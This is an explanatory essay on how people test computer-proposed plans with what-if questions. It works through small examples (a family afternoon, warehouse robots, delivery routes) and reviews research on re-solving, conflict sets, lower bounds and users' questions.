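# How people test machine-made plans with what-if questions

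## What a what-if question to a machine-made plan is

Computers now often propose delivery routes, timetables, medical treatment plans and the daily activities of Mars rovers, and a person then accepts, changes or rejects each proposal. A what-if question is one way to examine a proposal before deciding. The person names a change to the plan, its requirements or the assumed situation, and the computer works out what would follow.

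*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example. A parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to their sports match in one afternoon and evening. The match is worth 3 to the parent, cooking 2 and shopping 1. The match and the cooking both fall in the evening, so the parent cannot do both. That leaves six possible combinations, counting doing nothing. Match plus shopping has the highest total, 4, and cooking plus shopping totals 3.

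In mathematical form, let m, c and s stand for match, cooking and shopping, each equal to 1 if the activity is in the plan and 0 if it is not. The problem is then:

maximise 3m + 2c + s, subject to m + c ≤ 1

The inequality is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. The sum is the objective, the measure used to rank the acceptable plans. The planning model is the machine's formal description of the situation. It includes the constraints, the possible actions, and the data and forecasts about those actions. The solver is the program that searches for a plan that meets the constraints and scores well on the objective.

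Real problems have the same parts but far more combinations. *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (Liu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a delivery problem in which the data are the number of vehicles, the travel times and the hours when each customer accepts visits. A plan assigns customers to vehicles and puts each vehicle's visits in order. The constraints require every visit to fall within the customer's hours and leave the driver enough time to get there. The objective is the total distance, which the solver tries to minimize.

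### Three kinds of question

Suppose the computer proposes match plus shopping, and the parent is unhappy that nobody will cook.

She can edit the plan herself. If she swaps the match for cooking, the total becomes 3. If she swaps shopping for cooking, the computer reports a clash. If she takes out the match, only the shopping is left and the total is 1. The computer doesn't need to search in any of these cases, because it only has to check the edited plan against the constraints and add up its value.

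She can also change a requirement and let the solver work out the rest. If she insists on cooking, which adds the constraint c = 1, the solver drops the match and keeps the shopping, and the best total falls from 4 to 3. Running the solver again with the person's change held fixed is called re-solving, and it can give a quite different answer from editing the plan by hand. Removing the match by hand left a plan worth 1, while re-solving under the requirement "no match" adds cooking in the evening and returns a plan worth 3.

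The last kind of what-if question changes the assumed situation. If the match moves to a time that clashes with nothing else, the constraint m + c ≤ 1 disappears, all three activities fit and the total is 6. This question changes a fact about the world while the parent's wishes stay the same. The answer is useful only if the match can actually move, which she will have to find out from the club.

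Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, made similar distinctions for scientists who plan a Mars rover's day. One of his sample questions is what would happen if an action waited until 4pm. He suggests that the software would answer it by modifying the plan and simulating the result. The simulation might show that three other actions slip too, so that the rover photographs a rock after the direct sunlight has gone. Explaining why the plan uses one resource and not another might take more work, because the planner would have to run again with an extra constraint and someone would have to compare the two plans. The person asking has a contrast plan in mind, which is the alternative that the machine did not choose.

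There is a similar split in data analysis more widely. *PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 141 publications on what-if tools and separated tools that change a value and rerun the model from tools that set a restriction and search for inputs that satisfy it. Changing an input and rerunning was the most common pattern, at 49%, while setting a goal and searching for inputs accounted for 17%. Many of these tools use a predictive model, for example of diabetes risk or sales, and rerunning it takes a single calculation. A planner usually has to search again when an assumption changes, so the answer depends on how good the solver is.

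### Three ways a proposed plan can be bad

Solver error means the proposed plan is worse than another plan that the same planning model and objective allow. A program that offered the parent cooking plus shopping would make this error, since the better plan of match plus shopping was available. Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, deliberately built a poor solver to plan electricians' rounds. Its solutions were 30% worse than those of a good solver.

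People find this fault hard to see. Liu and colleagues point out in the same work that a user looking at one solution without obvious flaws can hardly tell whether a better one exists, but can easily tell which of two solutions is better, at least when the objective is well defined. That difference is a large part of the argument for what-if questions, because each answer gives the user a second plan to compare with the first.

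Model error means that the planning model misdescribes the real situation. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens (2005) give the example of airport gates in *A Framework for Designing and Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Optimization Systems*. A master schedule assigns planes to gates on the assumption that every flight arrives on time. On the day, some flights are late, and somebody has to revise the schedule. They also note that modellers may forget a constraint until they see a "solution" that violates it. According to the 2020 work on the problem-solving loop, some gap between the model and reality is unavoidable because a mathematical model has to simplify.

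Asking the same model more questions will not by itself reveal what the model leaves out. If the shop is shut that afternoon and the planning model doesn't include opening hours, every alternative the parent asks for that involves shopping will have the same defect, and she will notice it only if she knows the shop is shut.

Objective mismatch means that the solver optimises something other than what the person or organisation wants. This can happen because nobody has coded a preference into the objective, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues mention, or because a preference was given the wrong value. The parent may have given cooking a value of 2, then realise when she sees the plan that dinner matters more than the match because the family has eaten takeaway all week. Match plus shopping is still the best plan for the numbers she gave.

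Calling this her mistake would be a little unfair. According to Smith, the rover scientists had no clear idea at the outset of what was achievable, what their goals should be or how much each goal was worth. They worked it out by proposing and examining options. On this account, some preferences form only once there is a plan to object to, so even a carefully written objective would have missed them.

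### The working loop

A what-if question is usually one turn in a longer exchange. The computer proposes a plan, the person asks a question, the computer calculates what would change, and the person compares the result with the original plan. She then accepts the plan, amends it, rejects it or asks another question.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, spell out the middle of this loop in four stages:

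1. The user asks a question in ordinary language, such as why the plan leaves out an action.
2. The software derives a constraint from the question, in this case that the plan must contain the action.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model, which gives a hypothetical model.
4. The planner solves the hypothetical model, and the user compares the new plan with the original.

The user can then add more constraints while keeping the earlier ones, and stops when satisfied with either the explanation or one of the plans. For the parent, "why not cook?" becomes the constraint c = 1, the new plan is cooking plus shopping, and she compares its 3 points with the original plan's 4. She may keep the original, take the new plan, or reject both and ask a neighbour to drive the children, an option the model never included. Krarup and colleagues allow for this kind of outcome, in which a user ends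 up convinced that her own plan is better than any the planner produced.

Their loop handles only some what-if questions, however. It assumes that the person and the planner share the same actions, objects and goal, and essentially the same starting situation, but differ over constraints, preferences and the measure of a good plan. It can handle insisting on dinner but not moving the match, because moving the match removes a constraint and the method can only add them.

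In the version by Fouilhé and colleagues, each round has a set of goals under discussion, a smaller set that the next plan must meet, and a sample plan that meets them, if one exists. They gave participants a larger family afternoon to plan and did not give the software the values of the goals. The software could work out which goals fit together and what the person would have to give up for another goal, but participants had to weigh the values, such as 3 against 2, themselves. This makes the comparison step much harder for the person than in the formula above, where the solver has the values.

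Liu and colleagues start from a loop that was based on health professionals' comments on a tool for planning prostate cancer treatment. The loop adds two activities between proposal and decision. The user can lock the satisfactory parts of a solution and have the solver rework the rest. The user can also refine the model by adding, removing or changing constraints and objectives, which is the direct way to fix a model error once somebody has noticed it.

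Gathani and colleagues found that the systems they reviewed mostly support a single step, with one change and one result, although users need to chain several steps.

### What sets it apart from other explanations

A fixed explanation accounts for the plan as it stands. It can answer "Why is this activity in the plan?", which Smith considers relatively easy. The software traces which later actions and goals depend on the activity, and it doesn't need a second plan to do so. The parent could learn that shopping is in her plan because it adds a point and clashes with nothing, but she still wouldn't know what she would have to give up to have dinner.

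Counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse with what-if questions. They come from work on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who learns that the lender refused her a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have granted it if her income had been £45,000. The software starts from the desired outcome and looks for a change in the facts, ideally the smallest, that would produce it. In a what-if question, the person picks the change and the software computes the outcome.

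People can also ask what-if questions of classifiers. Gathani and colleagues give the example of asking a program called the What-If Tool whether a particular person would get the loan if the capital gain in the record rose from 3,411 to 20,000. The answer is a new yes or no, whereas a planner returns a whole new plan, which may differ from the old one in places the user never asked about. This is why comparing the plans takes up so much of the loop.

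The people asking also have different roles in the decision. Wachter and colleagues write for the person subject to a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or get a better result next time, whereas the parent, the rover scientist and the dispatcher are making the decision themselves.

The distinction is not always sharp. Fouilhé's software also accepts the question "How can I find time to cook dinner?" and replies that the person would have to give up the match. Here the person chooses the outcome and the software finds the least they must give up to get it, which is the counterfactual pattern applied to a plan.

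### From route planning by hand to interactive optimisation

Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on solvers for constrained problems since the 1950s. By 1971, researchers were pairing people with computers on the travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Such joint work is generally called interactive optimisation. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prefer "mixed-initiative optimisation" and require that the person and the system take turns working towards a solution to one problem and make different kinds of contributions.

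NASA's daily planning for its two Mars Exploration Rovers was a prominent early use. Smith recounts that human planners placed activities on timelines in a program called MAPGEN, which filled in details, enforced constraints and flagged violations when the planners moved activities. The approach worked well enough for later Mars missions to adopt similar systems. Smith complained that the program was used too late in each day's planning, after the scientists had settled their goals without help from planning software.

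A 2015 survey by Meignan and colleagues, which Zhang, Pazour and colleagues later took as the guide-post for a classification of their own, sorted the field by what the user does. Liu and colleagues summarise its main kinds of interaction in their 2018 work:

- Trial and error: the user adjusts constraints, objectives or solver settings and runs the optimisation again from the beginning.
- Interactive re-optimisation: the user changes the current solution and sees the effect, or has the solver improve the rest without overwriting the change.
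- Interactive multi-objective optimisation: the user balances objectives that conflict, such as cost and speed.
- Interactive evolutionary algorithms: the user judges solutions, and the program breeds new ones from those judgements.
- Human-guided search: the user steers the solver towards promising regions so that it finds good solutions sooner.

Trial and error and re-optimisation are what-if exploration in the plain sense, and balancing objectives often is. The other two, rating solutions and steering a search, fit less well because a person doing either is helping the solver and may not be asking what a particular change would do.

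### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof can establish what follows from a planning model for every plan the model allows, but not whether the model fits the world. Interviews and field reports can establish what people ask about plans at work and which tools they keep using, but without a comparison group they are weak evidence that anyone's decisions improved.

Laboratory experiments can measure that, because the researcher knows the best plan or has set the solver's quality in advance. Fouilhé and colleagues assigned the value of every goal and paid participants a bonus for getting close to the maximum, so the model's objective could hardly differ from the participants' own. Participants were also not planning a real afternoon, so the model could not misdescribe one. Such experiments show much more about whether people find good plans inside a given model than about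 whether they notice that the model or the objective is wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested lay participants on one moderately difficult task, and that experts may behave differently.

Simulator studies can bring back professional skill and time pressure. Researchers can also stage events that the planning model leaves out, though they still choose the events. Tests of language models can measure how often a program turns an ordinary question into the right formal one, or produces a plan that works. Such tests do not measure the person's decision at the end of the loop unless people take part. Measurements alone will not decide what oversight should achieve, which requires legal and theoretical argument.

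Kirkpatrick and colleagues caution that results carry over best to problems and operators like those in the evaluation. This applies to all the studies with people. For example, results from lay participants planning a family afternoon may not carry over well to an airline dispatcher rerouting aircraft around a storm.

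## Formal analysis: how answers are computed and what they prove

Krarup and colleagues illustrate their method with a small warehouse that has six shelves in a ring. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, must move pallet 1 from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must prepare a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and it cannot do so while carrying a pallet. The two robots cannot be at the same shelf at the same time. In the proposed plan, Jerry carries both pallets, one after the other, while Tom goes ahead and prepares the shelves. After preparing shelf 1, Tom moves to shelf 2. The plan takes 20.003 minutes, the shortest time this planning model allows.

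Tom's last move looks pointless, since nobody needs anything at shelf 2. Someone who doubts the move could delete it and have the software check the remaining plan. She could also ask what would happen if the move took longer than forecast, or forbid it and have the planner find another plan. If a plan can't meet all the goals, the software can work out which ones conflict. Each of these four computations proves something different.

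### Checking an edited plan and simulating changed conditions

To check an edited plan, the software steps through the actions in order, keeps track of where everything is, and tests each action's conditions. Without Tom's last move, the check fails at about 14.5 minutes, when Jerry is due to set off for shelf 1 with pallet 2, because Tom is still there. So the purpose of the move is to get Tom out of the way.

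The result doesn't depend on how good the solver is. But it covers only the one plan the person wrote, so it cannot show whether the robots could do the job some other way without the move.

Simulation steps through the plan the same way, but keeps the plan fixed and changes the conditions. Suppose the floor is wet and Tom's last move takes 5 minutes instead of 4. He frees shelf 1 at about 14 minutes, before Jerry needs it at 14.5, so the finishing time stays the same. If the move takes 7 minutes, Jerry sets off 1.5 minutes late and the job ends at about 21.5 minutes.

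These figures assume that Jerry waits. Any simulation needs a rule for delays, and a different rule would give different figures. The result also describes only the old plan under the new conditions. Another plan might work better on a wet floor, but finding it would take a new search.

### Sensitivity ranges

For one class of problems, a single solution can answer a whole range of what-if questions. A linear programme is a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums and the quantities can take fractional values. Suppose a depot has to send 10 tonnes of goods. Road transport costs £50 a tonne, rail costs £30 a tonne, and the train has room for 6 tonnes. With x tonnes going by road and y by rail, the problem is:

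minimise 50x + 30y, subject to x + y ≥ 10, y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

The best plan fills the train, sends the other 4 tonnes by road and costs £380. The solver can also report how much each number can change before a different plan becomes best. The depot should fill the train as long as rail costs less than £50 a tonne. At £40 the plan is the same and costs £440, while at £55 everything should go by road. At the original rail price, each extra tonne of room on the train saves £20, until there is room for all 10 tonnes.

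The ranges hold for only one change at a time. A rail price of £45 is inside its range, and so is a road price of £40, but if both happen together, road becomes cheaper and the plan changes completely.

They also fail when decisions come in whole units. Suppose the depot has to hire a lorry that carries 4 tonnes and costs £200, full or not. Room for a seventh, eighth or ninth tonne on the train saves nothing, because the depot still needs the lorry, but room for the tenth saves £80 at once. Routes, timetables and robot plans consist largely of such decisions, so a planning tool usually has to solve the problem again.

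### From a question to a restricted problem

In the warehouse, Tom passes shelf 6 early on, where pallet 2 is standing. A person might well ask why he doesn't take the pallet. The question goes through Krarup and colleagues' loop as follows.

1. The person picks a question form from a menu and fills in the action: why does Tom not load pallet 2 at shelf 6?
2. The constraint is that the plan must contain this action. The planner understands only actions, a starting situation and goals, so the software adds a marker that becomes true when Tom loads the pallet, and makes the marker one of the goals. No plan can then reach all its goals without the action.
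3. The same planner solves this restricted problem. In the new plan Tom prepares shelves 6 and 1, goes back for pallet 2 and delivers it himself, while Jerry waits at shelf 5 with pallet 1 until the way is clear. The plan takes 23.502 minutes.
4. The software checks the new plan against the original planning model and shows the two plans side by side, with colours for added, removed and rescheduled actions.
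5. The person can put her next question to the restricted problem, or go back to the original or to any earlier version.

The display marks what differs and gives both durations. Working out why Tom's detour costs 3.5 minutes is left to the person.

Krarup and colleagues support seven question types, which they drew from a study of the questions people ask about plans. Three of them look like this in the warehouse:

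| Question | Constraint | New duration |
|---|---|---|
| Why does Tom not load pallet 2 at shelf 6? | The plan must contain the action | 23.5 minutes |
| Why does Tom move from shelf 1 to shelf 2? | The plan must not contain the action | 23.5 minutes |
| Why does Tom prepare shelf 1 so early, and not at least 8 minutes later? | The plan must contain the action, and only after the later time | 27.5 minutes |

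The exact form of the question can change the answer. Another type of question asks why the plan has one action at a given moment instead of another. The software then keeps everything before that moment, carries out the person's action and plans again from there. If she asks why Tom prepares shelf 6 rather than loading pallet 2 at that moment, the new problem has no solution. Jerry is already carrying pallet 1, so both robots would be carrying pallets with no shelf ready to put them on. Yet the first row of the table shows that Tom can load pallet 2 if the rest of the plan can change too. The person could easily have meant either question.

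A plan can also satisfy a constraint in a useless way. When the question is why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner produces a plan in which he goes there and prepares it, but nobody uses the shelf. The rest of the plan is much the same, and it takes 3 minutes longer. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter translation, in which the requested action has to contribute to a goal. Tom then puts pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and picks it up again, and the plan takes 9 minutes longer than the original. The stricter translation therefore doesn't rule out pointless detours either.

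To see whether re-solving is fast enough for a conversation, they generated ten random questions of each of the seven types for each of 12 benchmark problems, 840 in all. The median extra planning time was under 4 seconds for every problem. They then added up to 12 constraints to each of 30 problems, and the planner could still find a plan within five minutes for 20 of them. For the other ten, it failed at some point as constraints were added, usually because of one awkward constraint rather than a gradual slowdown.

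### Conflict sets and correction sets

Re-solving returns one alternative plan. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues point out in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* that an answer based on conflicts between goals covers more, because it describes what all plans with the requested property have in common. In the earlier example, if no plan that includes cooking can also include the match, the parent knows that further searching is useless.

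A conflict set is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, although some plan can meet the rest if any one of them is dropped. A correction set is a set of goals that a person can give up to make all the others achievable together, where giving up only some of them would not be enough. Neither kind of set includes unnecessary goals, but it may not be the smallest set of its kind. For example, a problem can have one conflict set of two goals and another of five.

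In the family afternoon example, the goals are match, cooking and shopping, and no plan meets all three. Match and cooking form a conflict set, because no plan meets both but each is possible without the other. All three goals together are not a conflict set, because match and cooking still clash after the parent drops shopping. The only conflict set is therefore {match, cooking}, and the correction sets are {match} and {cooking}.

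*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) mentions a simple procedure for finding a conflict set, called the deletion filter. It starts with all the items and tries removing one at a time. Without shopping, the problem is still impossible, so shopping stays out. Without the match, it becomes possible, so the match goes back in, and the same happens with cooking. This leaves {match, cooking}. Each test needs a definite answer on whether any plan exists, so a solver that runs out of time can produce a false conflict.

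The conflict sets and the correction sets determine each other. To make the remaining goals achievable, the parent has to give up at least one goal from each conflict set. A set that contains at least one member of every set in a family is called a hitting set of that family, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being one. The correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets, and vice versa. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) credits this result to Reiter (1987) and to Liffiton and Sakallah (2008).

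Suppose the shop opens only during the match. The family now has two conflict sets instead of one, {match, cooking} and {match, shopping}. The parent can resolve both conflicts by giving up either the match or both cooking and shopping, so the correction sets are {match} and {cooking, shopping}. With the earlier values, she loses 3 points either way.

Now take the original afternoon again, with match plus shopping as the current plan, and let the parent ask, "What if I insist on cooking?" Fouilhé and colleagues compute the answer from the conflict sets. Let T be the goals that the current plan meets and Q the goals she asks about. The software takes every conflict set K that lies wholly within T and Q combined, and removes the goals in Q:

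answer = the smallest sets among { K \ Q : K ⊆ T ∪ Q }

"Smallest" means that the software discards any set that contains another. T is {match, shopping}, Q is {cooking} and K is {match, cooking}. Removing Q from K leaves {match}, so the software replies that she would have to give up the match. If no conflict set qualified, she could add cooking without losing anything. If the leftover set were empty, the goals she asked for would conflict with each other. If there were several leftover sets, she would have to give up at least one goal from each.

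To answer the earlier question about how to find time to cook, the software uses the correction sets. It ignores {cooking}, because the user wants to cook, and offers {match}.

Eifler and colleagues calculate all the conflict sets in advance, so the tool can answer questions without a new search. Sometimes the answer is that the user can add the goal she asked about to those she has insisted on. The planner looks for any plan that meets the required goals and doesn't try to meet others, so a plan may leave out a goal even when it doesn't conflict with them.

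The number of sets can be very large. If 20 goals form ten clashing pairs, there are ten conflict sets, but the person can drop either goal from each pair, which makes 2¹⁰ or 1,024 correction sets. If any 10 of the 20 goals fit into the day and no 11 do, every group of 11 is a conflict set, which makes 167,960 conflict sets. The main task in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment had 19 goals, with 224 conflict sets and 313 correction sets.

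*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a widely used package of solvers, warns that an impossible problem may have many different conflict sets and that programs for finding one generally don't guarantee the smallest. A tool therefore has to choose which to show, and a person who resolves that conflict may immediately find another.

### What a cheaper or a dearer plan proves

When the objective is to minimize cost, re-solving can prove something about the solver as well as the plan. The restricted problem keeps all the old constraints and adds one, so every plan it allows is also allowed by the original problem. Its cheapest plan therefore cannot cost less than the original problem's cheapest plan. If re-solving produces a valid plan that costs less than the solver's first plan, the first plan was not optimal.

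If the restricted plan nevertheless costs less than the proposal, the proposal was not the best plan available, because the solver could have offered the restricted plan instead. This proves that the solver made an error. Anyone can confirm the error without trusting the solver by checking that the new plan satisfies the original constraints and adding up its cost correctly.

Many of the random questions that Krarup and colleagues asked about the harder problems led to a better plan than the original. The largest improvement cut a plan for stacking crates from about 256 time units to about 171. I expect a person with some knowledge of the job to do better than chance, because they could aim their questions at weaknesses in the plan.

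If the restricted plan is worse than the original, the person's wish may really be the cause, or the solver may have done badly on the second run. Telling which requires a lower bound, a cost or distance that no allowed plan can go below. Solvers usually get one by dropping some constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. For example, if the shortest route that ignores customers' opening hours is 97 km, no route that respects them can be shorter.

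Suppose a solver proposes a 100 km delivery route, with a lower bound of 97 km. The dispatcher wants the driver to visit a particular customer first. Solving again with that constraint gives a 104 km route, with a lower bound of 101 km, so the request appears to add 4 km.

The true distance added by requiring the early visit is the difference in length between the best possible route with that visit and the best unrestricted route. Nobody has found either route for certain, but the best unrestricted route is between 97 and 100 km, and the best route with the early visit is between 101 and 104 km. The requirement therefore adds at least 101 − 100 = 1 km and at most 104 − 97 = 7 km.

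The 4 km figure is still right for choosing between the two routes on the screen, but not for telling the customer how much distance an early visit adds. The lower bound of 101 km does prove that an early visit adds some distance, since no route that includes it can match the 100 km proposal. Had that bound been 99 km, the added distance could have been anything from 0 to 7 km. In the warehouse, the original plan was known to be optimal, so having Tom load pallet 2 adds at most 3.5 minutes. Without a lower bound for the restricted problem, it might add less.

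Some tools are designed to return a plan that is not optimal. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, re-solve with the person's wish as a constraint but also penalise every change from the original plan. In their example, several people share a storage depot, and Alice asks why her bed is not in it. The new solution replaces Bob's bed, worth 4 points to him, with Alice's, worth 2 to her, for a loss of 2 points. Weights in the objective set the balance between quality and few changes. Fewer changes make the explanation shorter and easier to follow, but penalising changes heavily may make the loss larger than the wish requires, even if the solver makes no error.

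Lera-Leri and colleagues try to explain why a wish makes the plan worse. They add the wish as a constraint and require the new plan to be at least as good as the optimal one. If such a plan exists, the wish can be met without making the plan worse. If none exists, the software extracts a conflict set, this time made up of constraints instead of goals.

The example is a six-semester degree that starts in autumn. A student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4. If it were, the student could not take two later subjects that build on it until semester 6, because both run only in spring. A compulsory operating systems course requires one of those two subjects first, but it runs only in autumn, and the last autumn semester is the fifth. Moving Programming Fundamentals to semester 4 is therefore impossible, and the conflict set lists the rules responsible.

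If the quality requirement appears in the conflict set, Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude that the wish is possible but leads to a worse plan. This doesn't always follow, because a problem can have several conflict sets, and another might show that the wish is impossible even if a worse plan is acceptable. Their method also assumes that the solver has found a proven optimum. If it hasn't, failing to match the proposal's quality still proves that granting the wish makes the plan worse, but matching it may mean that the proposal was poor.

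A planner's failure to find a plan doesn't necessarily mean that none exists. In Krarup and colleagues' test, the planner ran out of time on 86 of the 840 restricted problems without proving any of those 86 impossible. Their interface reports only that it obtained no plan, so a person could easily conclude that her idea cannot work.

### Relaxed constraints and changed assumptions

The proof of solver error works only if the old problem also allowed every route that the new one allows. If the dispatcher relaxes a constraint, say by letting the driver work an hour longer, the new problem may allow extra routes. Finding a 92 km route would then not by itself show that the 100 km proposal was poor, since the shorter route may need the extra hour. She can check whether it fits the original working hours. If it does, it was available all along and the proposal was poor.

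Relaxing a constraint gives a test in the other direction. The 100 km route is still allowed, so if the solver now returns 103 km, it has made an error on the relaxed problem.

Changed assumptions are harder to handle because they can add some plans, remove others and change how the rest score. If roadworks lengthen one road and a new bypass shortens another, a new route of 95 km may be longer or shorter than the proposal was on the old map. The dispatcher can still compare the two routes by working out the length of both on the new map. She cannot blame the solver for a difference between lengths taken from different maps.

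*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026), a survey, sorts research on what-if questions by which elements of the planning problem change, when the reasoning starts, and why and how the changes are made. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) looks for the smallest permitted change to the problem that would give the plans a property the person wants. In one version, at least one plan must have the property, and in the other, every plan must have it. The first version may require no change, because the original problem may already allow a plan with the property, even though the planner chose a different one.

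### The limit set by a shared model

Lower bounds neither detect nor correct errors in the planning model, such as the shut shop in the family example. Suppose a bridge closed last week but the model still treats it as open, and both the 100 km route and the 104 km route cross it. The solver would give the same routes and distances as before the closure. Better solvers and tighter bounds would make the answers more accurate only for a map on which the bridge is open.

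Krarup and colleagues check each new plan against the original model. This catches mistakes in translating a question, but it can't catch mistakes in the model itself either.

Once the dispatcher knows about the closure, she can add a constraint that forbids the bridge and re-solve. Added constraints can only rule out options, so if the model wrongly left out an open bridge, someone would have to change the model.

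Some evidence has to come from outside the planning model. One of three common ways to get it is to run the route in an independent simulator that uses more detail than the solver. If the solver uses average travel times and the simulator uses times recorded for each hour of the day, the simulation may show the van reaching its last customer at 17:20, after the customer closes at 17:00. The simulator must be independent of the solver in whatever is being checked. If both use the same old map, for example, the simulation won't catch outdated information about a bridge.

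The dispatcher can also replace a single forecast with a range. Suppose the 100 km route takes 6 hours in light traffic and 8.5 hours in heavy traffic, while the 104 km route takes 6.5 and 7.5 hours. The shorter route is faster in light traffic, but in heavy traffic it can't be finished within an 8-hour shift. A dispatcher using a single average forecast could easily miss this. The range covers only the uncertainties that somebody thought to include, so a range of traffic forecasts would not account for the closed bridge.

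The model's predictions can be compared directly with past outcomes. If it predicted an average of 7 hours for the last fifty rounds and the drivers took 7 hours 40 minutes, its times are too short by nearly 10%, and some routes it accepts may not fit into a shift. But records exist only for the routes that drivers drove, so they can't show how the rejected alternatives would have gone. Records from before the closure would also make the model look more accurate than it is now.

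## Interviews and field reports: what people ask and which tools they use

A solver can prove a good deal about an alternative plan, but someone has to ask for one first. The questions people ask, and whether they have a tool that can answer them, depend on their work. The evidence comes from a small study of questions, interviews with professionals, and reports on tools built for a spacecraft, public workshops and a power grid.

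### What people ask about a finished plan

Krarup and colleagues took their seven question types from a study with 15 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. The participants were 21 to 39 years old and had no background in planning. Each watched three short animations: a family of five crossing a river under rules about sailing the boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot putting objects in their places on a grid.

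The participants replayed each animation and wrote down every question that came to mind, along with the moment that prompted it. They could ask anything about the first plan. For the other two, the researchers told them to ask only about particular decisions or actions. They took 44 minutes on average and wrote 168 questions in all, about 11 each.

Of these, 157 were "why" questions and only 11 were "what" or "how" questions. The instruction to ask about decisions can't explain this, because the share was highest for the first animation, where 65 of the 67 questions were "why" questions. Krarup and colleagues counted 151 questions, or 89.9% of the total, as contrastive, which means that they have the form "why A rather than B?". They sorted these as follows:

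| Question | Times asked |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan include this action, rather than leave it out? | 75 |
| Why does the plan have this action at this point, rather than a different one? | 35 |
| Why does the plan leave this action out, rather than include it? | 17 |
| Why does this action come before that one, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
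| Why does this action happen at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why does this action not happen within a certain period, rather than happen then? | 2 |

The other 17 questions were not contrastive or were beyond what the method can handle. About one in six of the contrastive questions concerned timing or order, so a tool that could only add and remove actions could not handle them. The counts for the rarer types are unreliable, since two questions could easily come from one person.

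The 89.9% figure also depends on what counts as a contrast. Krarup and colleagues follow a view from the social sciences that a "why" question typically implies an alternative, even if nobody mentions one. They retell a story in which someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person may have wanted to know why he robbed anyone at all.

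A question such as "Why did the truck go to the airport?" fits the most common type in the table whether or not the person has an alternative in mind. The study is therefore good evidence that people want reasons for particular decisions, but weaker evidence that they have an alternative plan in mind, which Krarup and colleagues do not assume. For someone without an alternative in mind, forbidding the action and re-solving may be more than they need. In the warehouse example, deleting Tom's last move and checking the rest of the plan was enough to show what the move was for.

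The participants also knew the rules of each small world before they started. At work, people often first have to find out what the planning model contains. Krarup and colleagues mention an earlier project that used a planner to automate drilling. Its users began with general questions, to make sure that they understood the model and that it was correct. They turned to questions about particular actions once they trusted the system and knew the model better.

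This order matters for oversight because the early questions are the most likely to expose a model error. None of the seven types in the table covers these questions, so a company that introduced a tool built around those seven types would also have to give its staff another way to question the model.

### What future users at a factory wanted to know

Fouilhé and colleagues collected their question types in an interview at a manufacturing company, with people who were going to use a planning system there. An earlier version of their method could only explain why a plan did not meet a goal. The interview added five more types of question. When no plan can meet all the goals that the user insists on, the user can ask:

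- Why is the task impossible?
- How can I make it possible?

When there is a plan, but it leaves out a goal, the user can ask:

- Why does the plan not meet this goal?
- What happens if I insist on it?
- Can the plan meet it?
- How can the plan meet it?

Most of these questions are about what to do next, whereas the people who watched the animations mostly asked about what had already happened, perhaps because they had no plan of their own to change. Fouilhé and colleagues do not rank the six types by how often factory staff would ask them, so the two lists show a difference in the types of question covered, but not in how often people ask them.

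In the interview, the human planners gave sample answers to questions beginning with "can", and these answers never considered giving up a goal that the plan already met. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore made the software answer such questions on the assumption that the user wants to keep every goal already met.

In the family example, when the plan includes the match, the answer to "Can I cook dinner?" is no, and the answer to "How can I find time to cook dinner?" is to give up the match. Both answers are correct under the software's definitions, but a parent who cares more about dinner than the match could take the first answer as final and never ask the second question. Wording may matter even more for people new to such a tool, because lay users in a pilot for the same project often struggled to think of questions.

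### Experts who asked for their options

Predictive process monitoring is a different kind of software, which uses records of past cases to forecast how a case still in progress will end, for example whether a patient will recover quickly. For *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight specialists in business processes, four of whom also had experience with machine learning. The specialists were given a set of forecasts and charts explaining them, but no way to try an alternative.

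The specialists worked through two invented cases, one about patients with fractures and one about a bank that closes accounts. One chart showed how strongly each fact about the case correlated with the forecast. Another showed how these correlations changed as the case went on. A third gave the average outcome of past cases for each value of a fact. The specialists thought aloud during interviews of 68 to 109 minutes, and the interviewers asked what they would do next, such as whether they would recommend rehabilitation.

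The eight interviewees generally found the charts easy to use, though most had some trouble at first. Deciding what to do was harder. Seven wanted more information about their choices, and one asked, "what are my degrees of freedom?" The interviewer had to remind another that doing nothing was also an option.

One specialist looked at a chart that gave a patient's lack of rehabilitation a value of −0.15 in her forecast. The specialist wondered whether prescribing rehabilitation would change the value to +0.85, and did not know what to assume. The chart explained the patient's current forecast but did not show what the forecast would be with rehabilitation, which the specialist needed to know to decide whether to prescribe it.

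Four of the specialists suggested some form of what-if analysis. The software could look for similar past cases in which someone had made the other choice. It could also let the user change a fact, such as whether the patient gets rehabilitation, and show the new forecast at once.

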